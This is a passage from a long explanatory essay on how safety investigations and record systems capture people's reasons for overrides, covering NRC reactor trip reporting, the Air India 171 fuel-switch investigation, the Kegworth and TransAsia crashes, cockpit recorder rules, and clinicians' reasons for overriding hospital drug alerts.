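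In a second item, the NRC asked how finely the plants' recorders could separate events in time and what they monitored. It expected some plants to change their recorders or computers. This item too followed from Salem, where the main clue was the order of two nearly simultaneous signals. Other parts of the letter dealt with the breakers, and one required that automatic signals at certain plants also operate the shunt trip.

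The letter required staff to find out why a reactor had shut down, which is slightly different from finding out why an operator had shut it down. An automatic trip is mostly explained by the signal that triggered it, but a reviewer of a manual trip also needs the operator's reason. A review could meet the letter's stated aims by finding that a pump had failed and the safety equipment had worked, without recording whether the operator had seen the pump fail or had reacted to something else.

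### What an event report must contain

American plants must also send the NRC a written licensee event report on certain kinds of event. The rule, section 50.73 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, dates from July 1983. The text in force in July 2026 appears in *Licensee event report system* on eCFR, the government's online edition of the code. Plants must report any manual or automatic trip, including accidental ones, unless it was part of a planned test or operating sequence. For some false signals, they may telephone instead of writing.

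The company has 60 days from discovering the event to submit its report, up from 30 before an amendment in 2000. Companies had supported the longer period because it gave them time to finish engineering studies and would mean fewer corrected reports. The delay doesn't affect computer printouts, but the operator may remember less. The same amendment required the company to telephone the NRC within four hours of an unplanned trip of a working reactor. This call is made much sooner after the event, but it comes from the company and need not include the operator's own words.

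The written report must include a narrative clear enough for a knowledgeable reader unfamiliar with the plant to understand the whole event. The rule then lists specific items. Suppose a feedwater pump fails, the water level in a steam generator falls, and an operator trips the reactor before the automatic system does. The rule deals with the four questions as follows.

| Question | What the rule requires | Would the report answer it? |
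|---|---|---|
| What did someone do, and when? | Safety responses started by hand or automatically, with approximate times | Yes |
| Who did it? | The name of a company contact who knows about the event | Not necessarily |
| What was it for? | No separate item, only the general narrative | Probably, in the company's words |
| What did the operator believe? | The causes and circumstances of any root cause related to human performance | Only if the company finds such a cause |

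The last row matters most when an operator acted correctly. In the invented case the root cause is the pump, so the company need not discuss the operator's thinking. The operator might have watched the level fall and judged that it would not recover, or might have misread a different gauge and tripped the reactor at the right moment by luck. The company could write the same report in both cases, and the misleading gauge would remain in use.

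### How the wording on human error changed

The rule once asked for more detail. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the notice that amended it, quotes the earlier wording in full. Companies had to describe operator actions that affected the course of the event, including errors and faulty procedures that contributed to it. For each error by a member of staff, they had to give four further details:

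- whether it was a cognitive error or a procedural error
- whether it broke an approved procedure, followed from a fault in one, or concerned a task that no procedure covered
- any unusual conditions, such as heat or noise, that directly contributed to it
- what type of employee was involved, such as a licensed operator or a contractor

The rule's examples of a cognitive error included "failure to recognize the actual plant condition", so a company had to report errors that staff made because they held a false belief about the plant. The Three Mile Island operators' errors would have fitted this description.

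The old categories worked less well for Davis-Besse because they had no obvious place for a slip. The operator had understood the condition of the plant and knew which system should be running, so the error did not match the examples of a cognitive error. The only other choice was "procedural error", but the operator had not chosen the wrong procedure or misunderstood the right one.

The current text replaces all of this with one sentence, which requires the company to discuss the causes and circumstances for each "human performance related root cause". The NRC said it made the change because the old rule was more detailed than necessary. It said the details would stay in its reporting guidelines, which explain the rule and are now published as *Event Report Guidelines*.

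The NRC had first proposed wider wording that covered any human performance problem that contributed to an event. Most commenters objected that this would require them to do far more investigation, and wanted the rule to cover only staff errors that were root causes. The NRC accepted the limit to root causes but kept the broader phrase "human performance", because a bad procedure could also be a root cause. It said it had meant to clarify the old requirement, not to expand it.

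Moving the detail into guidelines may have changed little for a conscientious company. But the binding text no longer requires a report to say whether someone misunderstood the state of the plant, so a false belief that contributed to an event without being a root cause can now go unreported. The Davis-Besse slip might be an example, because a company could reasonably treat the pumps and the control system as the root causes and pressing the wrong buttons as a contributing factor.

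One organisation asked the NRC to consider a tick-box report form, arguing that it would make the data easier to enter, more consistent and less ambiguous. The NRC declined because it had not proposed such a form and developing a sound one would delay the rule.

The 2000 notice also shows that an operator's intention can affect the duty to report. The NRC classed unintentional manual safety-system signals as "invalid", along with false automatic ones, reasoning that neither usually reflects a plant condition that calls for the safety system. For many of these events, it no longer required a prompt telephone call. To apply this distinction honestly, a company has to find out whether the operator meant to act.

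The reporting rules may change again. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor regulations, according to a summary on an industrial security news site (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). Its aims include updating the requirements for reporting non-emergency events and reducing routine reporting and record-keeping. What appears to be the same proposal is due to become final on 31 March 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026). It is unclear from the stated aims whether the sentence on human performance would change.

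### Departing from the licence in an emergency

A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are detailed limits on how staff may run the plant. Following them in an emergency could make matters worse, so section 50.54(x) of the same code allows departures from the licence if two conditions are met. The action must be reasonable and immediately necessary to protect public health and safety, and no action that the licence permits and that would give adequate or equivalent protection can be "immediately apparent".

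These conditions depend partly on what the staff knew at the time. Engineers with several weeks and complete data may find a lawful alternative that nobody in the control room could have seen. The test under the rule is whether the alternative was apparent then, so a fair judgment requires evidence of what the staff believed and which options they had considered.

Section 50.54(y) requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve the departure before anyone acts. NRC's notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* clarifies that no one of lower rank may approve it. A parallel rule for reactors licensed under Part 53, a set of regulations the NRC completed in March 2026, also allows a "generally licensed reactor operator" to approve a departure, according to the eCFR.

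Requiring approval can leave useful evidence even if nobody writes anything down. An operator who has to ask permission will normally say what they want to do and why, so a second person hears the reason before the outcome is known. This safeguard is weaker when the senior operator wants to act, because they can both propose and approve the departure.

Neither paragraph requires anyone to record the reasons at that moment. The company must telephone the NRC within an hour of departing from its technical specifications under this rule, and must also include the departure in a written event report. The call is the first time the rules involve anyone outside the plant. If the caller explained the danger as the staff understood it, and which lawful options they had considered and rejected, the call would leave much better evidence than a report written two months later.

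The NRC's commissioners considered the proposed rule in the early 1980s. According to an NRC record of the decision, Commissioner Roberts wanted the agency to weigh the circumstances carefully before taking enforcement action against a plant that had departed from its licence in an emergency. An operator who expects the agency to do this has less reason to hide what they believed or to hesitate before acting.

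## Aircraft engines shut down in flight: Air India 171 and two earlier crashes

American pilots, like nuclear operators, may break the rules in an emergency. Section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations lets a pilot in command who has to act immediately depart from the flight rules as far as the emergency requires. The pilot has to send the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a written report only if the agency asks for one, and a pilot who dies in the emergency can't provide it.

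On 12 June 2025 an Air India Boeing 787 lost power in both engines seconds after takeoff from Ahmedabad, when both fuel switches moved to cutoff. Both pilots died, and by 1 December 2026 investigators had not published a final report explaining why the switches moved. In two earlier crashes, at Kegworth in England in 1989 and in Taipei in 2015, crews with one failing engine shut down the healthy one. Investigators learned much more about what those crews believed, because the Kegworth pilots survived and the Taipei captain had said aloud what he was doing.

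### Air India 171: the recorded sequence

Flight 171 was leaving for London Gatwick with 242 people on board. It crashed into a medical college hostel less than a nautical mile beyond the runway, killing 241 of those on board and 19 people on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) is leading the investigation. The times below are in UTC and come from the AAIB's *Preliminary Report* (2025).

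| Time | Recorded event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | The aircraft leaves the ground |
| About 08:08:42 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards the fuel switches for engines 1 and 2 go from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | An emergency turbine, driven by the airflow, begins to supply hydraulic power |
| About 08:08:52 | The switch for engine 1 goes back to RUN |
| 08:08:56 | The switch for engine 2 goes back to RUN |
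| About 08:09:05 | One of the pilots makes a Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | The recording ends |

Both engines relit, and engine 1 had begun to recover speed, but the aircraft was too low for this to save it.

On the cockpit voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off, and the other replies that he did not. The investigators paraphrased these remarks and did not identify the speakers or give a time for the exchange.

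This exchange is the only account from the moment itself that investigators have released, and it deals with the action rather than the purpose. The pilot who asked the question seems to have believed that his colleague had cut off the fuel, but it is not known why he thought so. The colleague's denial may have been true, an honest error by someone who had moved the switches without realising it, or deliberately false. It is impossible to tell which from a written version of the exchange.

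The purpose of the later movements is easier to infer. When a pilot returns a fuel switch to RUN in flight, the engine's computer automatically tries to restart the engine. If a pilot moved the switches back, he almost certainly wanted the engines running again.

### What a recorder senses at a switch

The aircraft carried two recorders, each storing both flight data and cockpit sound. The rear one was too badly damaged for a normal download. The AAIB recovered about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio from the forward one.

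A flight data recorder receives electrical signals from sensors and switches around the aircraft. It samples each signal at intervals, and for a two-position switch it stores the position the signal indicates. Because of the intervals, the one-second gap between the changes in the Air India switch signals is approximate. The signal is the same whichever pilot moves the switch, and whether or not the movement is deliberate. In principle, a fault in the switch or its wiring could also produce the same signal without anyone touching the switch.

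Other recorded data can rule out some of these possibilities. The speeds of both engines began to fall from their take-off values as the fuel supply stopped, so it is unlikely that only the recording was wrong. The falling speeds do not show what stopped the fuel.

The fuel switches have a lock to prevent accidental movement. In December 2018 the FAA issued a bulletin after Boeing 737 operators reported switches installed with the lock disengaged. The switches on the Air India aircraft had a similar design. According to the AAIB, the airline had not carried out the inspections the FAA suggested, because the bulletin was advisory. Engineers had replaced the aircraft's throttle control module in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unrelated to the fuel switches, and nobody had reported a defect in the switches since 2023. A disengaged lock would make it easier to move a switch by accident, but a knock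 would still have to move both switches.

Investigators found both switches in the RUN position in the wreckage, which agrees with the recorder. They found the thrust levers near idle, but the recorder showed the levers at take-off power until impact. The crash or the fire probably moved them, so the position of a control in the wreckage is weak evidence of what a pilot did.

Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) reports, without giving a source, that the engines' control computers have their own memory, which could help show where the cutoff command originated. If this is right, the memory might distinguish an electrical fault from a real movement of the switches, but it would not show who moved them or why.

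### Reconstructing the pilots' actions and state of mind

Investigators turned from examining the aircraft to examining its pilots. In July 2026 the bureau told India's Supreme Court that it had prepared a transcript of the voice recording and conducted a "psychological autopsy", according to The Straits Times' *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). In a psychological autopsy, specialists try to work out a dead person's state of mind from interviews with people who knew them and from medical and other records. The court filing did not name the subject or include any findings.

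Investigators had also interviewed other 787 pilots and crew members who had flown with the two men, and visited the pilots' families. These witnesses can describe a pilot's health, habits and troubles, but they were not in the cockpit on the accident flight, and hindsight may make an ordinary bad week seem significant. A psychological autopsy may help investigators judge whether a pilot could plausibly have intended harm, but it is poor evidence that he acted on that intention.

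The government told the court in late July that simulator tests were complete, as reported in The Free Press Journal's *Air India AI-171 Crash* (2026). It gave no results. Such tests can show whether a crew could have recovered the aircraft and how it responds when someone moves the switches in a given order, but not why anyone moved them.

There is little public evidence about the switches, and one widely reported test concerned a different aircraft. On 2 February 2026 an Air India pilot reported a possible defect in a fuel switch after flying another 787 from London to Bengaluru. The New Indian Express' *Govt says Boeing found no fault in Dreamliner fuel switch* (2026) reports that Boeing examined the locking mechanism and found nothing abnormal, while an inspection of the complete thrust control module was still under way. This finding is mildly reassuring about the design, but it is not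 evidence about the condition of the switches on Flight 171.

By July the bureau had completed 49 of its 66 procedural steps, according to Mishra in *AAIB tells Supreme Court AI171 crash probe may conclude within six weeks*. It expected a draft final report in October. Other countries taking part would then have 30 to 60 days to comment. On 18 November the government's lawyer told the court that the work was almost finished, and the judges adjourned the case for two weeks (Hindustan Times, *Air India crash probe at ‘fag end’, Centre tells Supreme Court*). The government had set no date for publication, according to Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

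### Disputed explanations

Newspapers began to report a deliberate act within weeks of the crash. In 2025 Reuters reported an early assessment by US officials that the pilots' recorded conversation supported the view that the captain had cut off the fuel, according to The Straits Times. In 2026 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, citing sources in Western aviation agencies, reported that the final report would attribute the crash to an "almost certainly" intentional act by one of the pilots. The bureau replied that it had reached no final conclusions and called such reports "incorrect and speculative", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No final conclusions in AI 171 crash probe’* (2026).

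The unnamed officials may have known more about the recording than the public does. But nobody outside the investigation can check their account against it, and even a reliable account of who moved the switches would not explain why. There is no official finding that either pilot cut off the fuel, deliberately or by accident.

Captain Sumeet Sabharwal's father, Pushkaraj Sabharwal, has asked the Supreme Court for an independent inquiry led by a retired judge. He says officials who visited his home implied that his son had cut off the fuel. He and the Federation of Indian Pilots, which joined his petition, argue that investigators leaned towards human error without ruling out a failure of the aircraft's electrical or digital systems.

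India's Supreme Court judges told the captain's father in 2025 that nobody could blame his son and that, whatever the cause, "it is not the pilots", according to Hindustan Times' *SC says pilots not to blame in Air India crash*. The judges made these remarks in court before the investigation had finished, and they were not a finding about the cause. The judges also described the captain as the pilot who denied cutting off the fuel, but the preliminary report had not established which pilot said this.

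The federation has raised objections about the aircraft's electrical history. On 9 January 2022, the aircraft was descending towards Frankfurt when the crew received a warning about one of its main power lines. They landed safely. An engineer cleared the fault messages and signed the aircraft back into service, then inspected a power distribution panel and found burn marks on a large switch, its wiring and its box. These details come from log entries described in NDTV's Hindi report *अहमदाबाद क्रैश से 3 साल पहले ही जल गया था AI-171 वाला*, which says engineers reportedly replaced the panel that year.

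The federation asks investigators to check whether the earlier fault had anything in common with the systems involved in 2025. It does not claim that this damage caused the crash. The request is reasonable, but an electrical explanation would still have to account for signals from two switches changing one second apart and then changing back.

A second objection concerns how quickly the emergency turbine supplies hydraulic power. The preliminary report puts this at about five seconds after the loss of fuel, but the federation has pointed to simulator tests in which it took 18 seconds. *Air India crash lawyer challenges RAT timeline in preliminary probe report* (The News Minute, 2026) attributes the 18-second figure to D. Michael Andrews, an American lawyer who represents more than 130 people affected by the crash. Andrews argued that if the real turbine were that slow, it must have deployed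 several seconds before the fuel stopped, perhaps because of an earlier fault. He also said that images from an airport camera appeared to show the turbine extended while the aircraft was still on the runway.

If this were right, the movement of the switches could be a result of the emergency rather than its cause. The weak point is the simulator, because simulators are built to train pilots and may not reproduce the turbine's timing accurately. According to Republic World's *Air India Flight AI171 Probe* (2026), the federation asked the authorities to repeat the test and explain the difference. It has not insisted on the 18-second figure. Camera footage with a verified clock would be better evidence than either side's simulator.

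The federation also ran its own simulator tests. Engineers quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Simulator Data Sheds New Light On AI Flight 171 crash* concluded that the engines had probably failed first and that the crew had touched the switches only while trying to restart them. In Boeing's emergency drill for the loss of both engines, pilots move the fuel switches to CUTOFF and then back to RUN. On this account, the pilots had seen a real failure and were following the right procedure, and the same switch signals would have come from an attempt to save the aircraft.

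The published evidence fits this account poorly. The AAIB described the engines as losing speed when the fuel stopped and did not mention an earlier loss of power. A pilot who knew his colleague was carrying out a restart drill would also have had little reason to ask why he had cut off the fuel. But the bureau has not published the detailed engine data, so outsiders cannot check the order of events.

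### Kegworth: the survivors explain a wrong choice

On 8 January 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was flying from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in its left engine. The aircraft shook violently and smoke entered the cockpit. The crew throttled back the right engine, later shut it down, and turned towards East Midlands Airport. The damaged left engine failed during the approach, and the aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

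The flight data showed that the right engine had been running steadily when the crew throttled it back. On the voice recording, the captain asked which engine was causing the trouble, and the first officer began to say "left" before he said that it was the right one. The captain told him to throttle it back. These recordings established that the crew had picked the wrong engine, but not why they thought it was the faulty one.

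Both pilots survived, so Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch could interview them. The captain said he thought the smoke was coming forward from the passenger cabin. He believed the cabin's air came mostly from the right engine, so he suspected that engine. This reasoning might have been right for other aircraft he had flown, but on the 737-400 some of the cabin's air came from the left engine. He also said he seldom looked at the vibration gauges because he had found them unreliable on other aircraft.

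The first officer's purpose was still clear, but he could not remember what he had seen on the instruments that made him name the right-hand engine. The captain's explanation is more useful, though he gave it later and may have made his thinking sound more orderly than it was in the roughly 20 seconds before he gave the order.

The error was a mistake rather than a slip. As at Three Mile Island, the first results seemed to confirm the crew's belief. The shaking and smoke eased when the crew throttled back the right engine. This happened because switching off the automatic throttle had let the damaged left engine settle at a lower speed.

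The captain later began to review the symptoms aloud, but a radio message interrupted him. Several passengers and cabin crew had seen flames from the left engine, and some heard the captain announce that the trouble was on the right. None of them told the pilots about the contradiction.

The interviews linked the shutdown of the wrong engine to the pilots' knowledge of the new aircraft and to gauges they had learned from experience to ignore. Without the interviews, investigators might have concluded that a pilot had moved the wrong lever by accident.

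### TransAsia 235: a captain who spoke as he acted

On 4 February 2015, a TransAsia Airways ATR 72, a twin-engined propeller aircraft, took off from Taipei with 58 people on board. A faulty signal caused an automatic system to feather the right propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that it stopped producing thrust. The aircraft could have flown on its left engine, but the crew reduced that engine's power and then shut it down. The aircraft hit a road bridge and fell into a river, killing 43 people, including everyone in the cockpit.

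Taiwan's Aviation Safety Council could not interview the pilots, but the voice recording contained much of what it would have asked them about. Within seconds of the first warning, the captain said he would pull back the throttle of engine one, the left engine. The other pilot told him to wait and cross-check, and later said engine two had lost power, but the crew went on to shut down engine one. Shortly before the crash, the captain said he had "pulled back wrong side throttle".

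His last remark makes a deliberate crash very unlikely and shows that by then he knew which engine had failed. His first remark is harder to interpret. He named engine one before he moved its lever, so he did what he said he would do. He may have believed that the left engine had failed, which would be a mistake, or he may have known that it was the right one and given it the wrong number, which would be closer to a slip.

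The investigators checked his training records. Instructors had noted that he tended to get nervous and could misspeak, which supports the second possibility but doesn't prove it. The council could still explain broadly how the accident happened. The crew acted before completing the procedure for identifying the failed engine, and the captain did not respond properly to the other pilot's warning.

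Airlines teach pilots to announce important actions so that a colleague can catch an error. The announcements also leave evidence, as asking a senior operator for permission can in a nuclear plant. In the short exchange released from Flight 171, nobody says they are about to move the fuel switches, though the full transcript may contain more.

### Who may hear the recordings

India's investigators have refused to release the voice recording to the captain's father or the public, citing Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the annex as the standard for accident investigations. The annex's stated aim, like that of the safety investigations described earlier, is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame.

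Annex 13 restricts the use of voice recordings, cockpit images, witness statements and private medical information outside the investigation. A country may release them for another purpose only if a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to this and future investigations. Countries must also keep the audio and images in these recordings from the public. The final report may include transcript excerpts relevant to the analysis.

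India's rules follow the same pattern. According to The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026), Rule 17(1) of the country's 2025 investigation rules bars disclosure of witness statements, communications between people who operated the aircraft, medical information, and voice recordings and their transcripts, unless the central government decides otherwise. Rule 17(5) prohibits releasing cockpit sound and images to the public. The bureau called this prohibition absolute, which seems truer of the sound itself than of a written transcript, which the government can apparently release.

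The bureau's main argument is that witnesses will become guarded or refuse to help if they know their words may appear in a lawsuit, and investigators will then learn less. It told the court that media speculation blaming the pilots had already made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive".

The argument for confidentiality is strong for interviews, because a witness can choose to stay silent, but weaker for cockpit recordings, because the microphone runs whether or not the pilot wants to cooperate. Pilots might still say less in the cockpit if they expected strangers to hear them. That would be a serious loss, since the captain's words in the TransAsia crash were the best evidence of his error.

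Keeping the recording secret also causes problems. The families and the pilots' federation cannot test the investigators' account, and unnamed officials have described the conversation instead. In this case, witnesses stopped talking even though the bureau had kept the recording confidential. Investigators can publish a transcript without releasing the sound. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does this for relevant cockpit conversation, and Taiwan's investigators published a transcript of the TransAsia recording. A transcript of the Air India exchange with times and speakers would answer some of the present questions without letting the public hear the pilots' last moments.

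### The case for and against cockpit cameras

A camera aimed at the controls between the Air India pilots could have shown whether a hand moved the fuel switches and, if so, whose. It might also have shown a fumble or a look of surprise, which would help identify a slip.

The NTSB recommended in 2000 that the FAA require crash-protected image recorders in airliner cockpits, and it has repeated the recommendation since. The 1999 crash of EgyptAir 990 was one of those that prompted the NTSB's interest. American investigators attributed that crash to the relief first officer's actions, while Egyptian investigators blamed a mechanical fault. Video of his hands might have settled the disagreement. After the Air India crash, Willie Walsh, head of the airline trade body IATA, said that video could significantly help investigators.

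Pilots' unions have long opposed cockpit video recording. They fear that employers would use the footage for discipline and that someone would leak footage of pilots dying. They also argue that investigators would learn more from better flight data. The leaks about Flight 171 make the fear of leaked footage hard to dismiss, even if the law strictly protected the recordings.

The usefulness of a cockpit camera also depends on what investigators still need to learn. At Kegworth, a camera would have shown the first officer closing the right throttle, which investigators already knew about, but not the captain's theory about the cabin air. Video would be much more useful for Flight 171, where even the physical cause of the switch signals is in dispute, though investigators would still have to infer the purpose of any action it showed.

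The FAA had not made cockpit cameras compulsory on airliners when Flight 171 crashed. ICAO has adopted a narrower standard for aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms whose makers applied for type approval from 2023 onwards. It requires a crash-protected recorder to capture what the crew's electronic displays showed and how the crew operated switches and selectors. The Boeing 787 is an older design, so the standard does not cover it. ICAO's guidance on cockpit images lets designers leave the pilots' heads and shoulders out of view, which would protect some of their privacy while still showing their hands.

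Some smaller aircraft already carry cameras. On 30 October 2026, a helicopter crashed in the Indian state of Uttarakhand, killing all six people on board. Investigators recovered a cockpit camera, according to ETV Bharat's *AAIB Fails To Point Out Definitive Cause Of October 30 Chamoli Helicopter* (2026). The helicopter had no voice recorder because the regulations did not require one for its weight. The camera's images may show what the pilot did, but investigators will have no separate voice recording to help explain why.

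## Hospital overrides: what happens when people are asked for a reason every time

Many hospitals already collect a reason at the moment of an override, which crash and reactor investigators often lack. When a doctor prescribes a drug that might harm the patient, the computer shows a warning, and the doctor may have to give a reason before continuing. Clinicians have made millions of these entries. Researchers can check some of them against the patient's chart, which shows what the clinician did next.

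Asking clinicians for a reason at every override has had mostly discouraging results. They often leave the reason blank, choose an option that explains nothing, or promise a test that they never order. A fatal override at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee in 2017 raised a different problem, because the nurse explained herself at length and prosecutors used her explanations against her.

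### From warning to override

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the software at 36 primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other medicines, using about 5,000 rules on drug interactions. If the combination is life-threatening, the doctor has to give up one of the drugs. If the interaction is minor, a notice appears without interrupting the order. If the combination is likely to cause serious injury, the doctor can either cancel the order or override the warning.

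To override, the doctor must choose a reason from a menu:

- a promise to monitor the patient, worded "Will monitor as recommended"
- a promise to change the dose
- a statement that the patient has taken both drugs before without trouble
- a statement that no other drug would be suitable
- "Other", with a box for an explanation in free text

Suppose a doctor prescribes simvastatin for cholesterol to a patient who takes amlodipine for blood pressure, a combination that often set off the warning. The doctor might plan to test for muscle damage, might know that the patient has taken both drugs for years, or might not have read the warning. In each case the doctor can pick "Will monitor as recommended", and the entries will be identical.

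### How often clinicians override, and how often they are right

Karen Nanji and colleagues carried out two large studies of these warnings. The National Academy of Medicine's *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* summarises the earlier one, which covered about two million drug orders. Clinicians overrode 82,889 of the alerts, according to the news site HealthExec. The later study, *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (Nanji, Seger and colleagues, 2017), examined three years of alerts at a 793-bed hospital, and Becker's Hospital Review reported its main figures. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, summarises a separate study of allergy warnings.

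| Alerts studied | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,849 drug-interaction alerts in primary care, 2009 to 2011 | 60% | 68% of a sample of 496 | Slight and colleagues |
| 157,483 alerts of all types, outpatients | 53% | 53% | National Academy of Medicine |
| Allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, inpatients | 73% | About 60% | Becker's Hospital Review |
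| More than 150,000 allergy alerts | 81% of inpatient alerts, 77% of outpatient alerts | More than 96% | AHRQ PSNet |

Rates elsewhere are similar or higher. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

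"Appropriate" here means that a reviewer thought the override was medically reasonable, not that the clinician gave the real reason. The proportion rated appropriate depends heavily on the type of alert. In Nanji's outpatient study, reviewers approved of 92% of allergy overrides but only 12% of those for patients with poor kidney function. The figure for kidney alerts in the inpatient study was 2.2%.

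Clinicians are right to ignore many of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 28 of the 382 alerts reviewed were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen the drugs because physicians often overrode their alerts. Clinicians who see too many useless warnings may start to dismiss the useful ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue.

A 2026 study, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, counted 101,492 allergy alerts in 2023, or about 11 for each patient who had any. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of those where the recorded allergy was life-threatening. Most of these overrides may have been sensible, given the approval rate for allergy overrides in the earlier work, but clinicians who dismiss nearly every alert are unlikely to think hard about the reason they enter.

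### Checking the reasons against the charts

Slight and colleagues judged whether overrides were appropriate and also checked the stated reasons against patients' charts. They randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. An expert panel set aside 158 as inappropriate, and a pharmacist then read the charts for the other 338. A physician independently reviewed 80 of these charts, and the two reviewers agreed closely.

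| Reason entered | What the pharmacist looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | An order for the test within a set time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | A changed dose, or the right monitoring | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | Enough time on the newer drug for it to build up in the body | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| Other, with the box left empty | Any possible reason in the notes | 70 of 80 (88%) |

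The reason clinicians chose most often, "Will monitor as recommended", was also the least reliable. They chose it for 44% of the 496 overrides, but they ordered the recommended test in time in only about a third of the cases that the pharmacist checked. The deadlines ranged from three days for methotrexate, a drug that can damage the bone marrow, to 12 weeks for a test of muscle damage.

A doctor who promised to order a test and didn't may have meant to and forgotten, which Reason would call a lapse, or may have decided later that the patient did not need it. Some clinicians probably chose this option because it was the quickest way past the warning, but no one can tell from a chart which clinicians did this and which forgot. Staff physicians, the more experienced group, did what they had said in about half of their cases, while other clinicians did so in about three-quarters.

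Statements about the past turned out to be true more often than promises were kept. But the pharmacist could confirm only that the patient had taken both drugs for long enough, not whether the patient had felt well on them.

The blank explanation boxes are harder to interpret. Clinicians chose "Other" 98 times but gave an explanation only 18 of those times. For most of the rest, the pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes, and in 47 cases someone had already prescribed the two drugs together. These clinicians may well have had a good reason and not bothered to enter it. But the pharmacist inferred these reasons afterwards, and a reviewer who looks for a plausible reason in a long chart will often find one.

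The sample came from the heaviest overriders, so the average clinician's entries may be more reliable. But the pharmacist checked only overrides that the panel had approved, and the reasons given for inappropriate ones may have been less reliable.

### Menus that collect promises

The most common reasons in later studies were also promises. In Medina, "Will monitor as recommended" was again the most common, at 33%, followed by a promise to adjust the dose. In the 2026 allergy study, clinicians most often chose "Interaction noted, will take precautions" (43%). The next most common, "Chart Review: No Action" (29%), records the clinician's decision but not the reason for it.

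*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, published in 2025, concerns a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Clinicians overrode it 742 times. Each time, the menu let them choose "Other" or a promise to do something, such as repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. They chose a promise in 661 of the overrides.

The same clinicians also typed 98 comments, which were much more informative about why clinicians reject a warning than the 661 promises were. Some wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, some disagreed with the recommendation, and some thought another doctor should decide. The menu had no option for any of these beliefs.

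Free text has worked badly elsewhere. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covered more than four million overrides at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 38% of them. For another 43%, they picked "physician approved override" from a menu of eleven options, which indicates who took responsibility but not why the alert was overridden. They typed something in fewer than one case in 200, and 68% of what they typed was meaningless, such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

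### Changing the menu, the text box and the number of alerts

None of these studies compared a long menu with a short one in the same hospital. Clinicians had five options at the Harvard practices and eleven at the Saudi hospitals, and in both places they chose a single option that revealed little about their thinking for more than 40% of overrides. The sites differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion, but the wording of the options may matter more than their number.

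The Harvard system required a reason, and clinicians were supposed to explain "Other", but they left the box empty in 80 of 98 cases. If the software had refused to accept an empty box, clinicians might have typed more explanations or more strings of random letters. The blood-pressure study suggests that clinicians will write something useful when they have an objection, so an optional box could be worth having even if most people ignore it.

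Hospitals can also show fewer warnings. Experts had removed unimportant rules from the Harvard system before the study by Slight and colleagues, and clinicians there overrode 60% of the interaction alerts that required a response. Slight and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study of a system whose alert threshold was too low, where physicians overrode 89% of high-severity interaction alerts. Removing rules therefore probably helped, though the comparison is between different systems. The stated reasons were still not trustworthy, because clinicians made the unkept promises after the rules had been removed.

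Some alerts are faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from 2025, describes a reminder to check a newly admitted patient's home medicines that also appeared when an outpatient clinician opened the record. The correct reason for dismissing it is that the alert is wrong. If the menu doesn't offer that reason, the clinician must enter something false or unhelpful, and the engineers don't get a report of the fault.

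These results do not transfer directly to emergency stops. A doctor may override several warnings in a morning, whereas most reactor operators seldom stop a reactor in an emergency, so the operators are less likely to treat a request for a reason as routine. But they may have much less time to answer it.

### Vanderbilt, 2017: what the cabinet recorded

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt, went to get a sedative for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient with a brain bleed who was anxious about a scan. The doctor had ordered Versed, a brand name for midazolam. Vaught instead took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She injected it and left. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died early the next morning.

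The drug came from a dispensing cabinet, a computerised store that normally releases only what a doctor has ordered for that patient. An override gives staff access to many more drugs for use in emergencies. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, Vaught typed "VE" and found no Versed, not realising that she needed to search for the generic name. She then used the override and typed "VE" again, and the cabinet showed vecuronium. By her own account, she was talking to a trainee and chose the first drug on the list.

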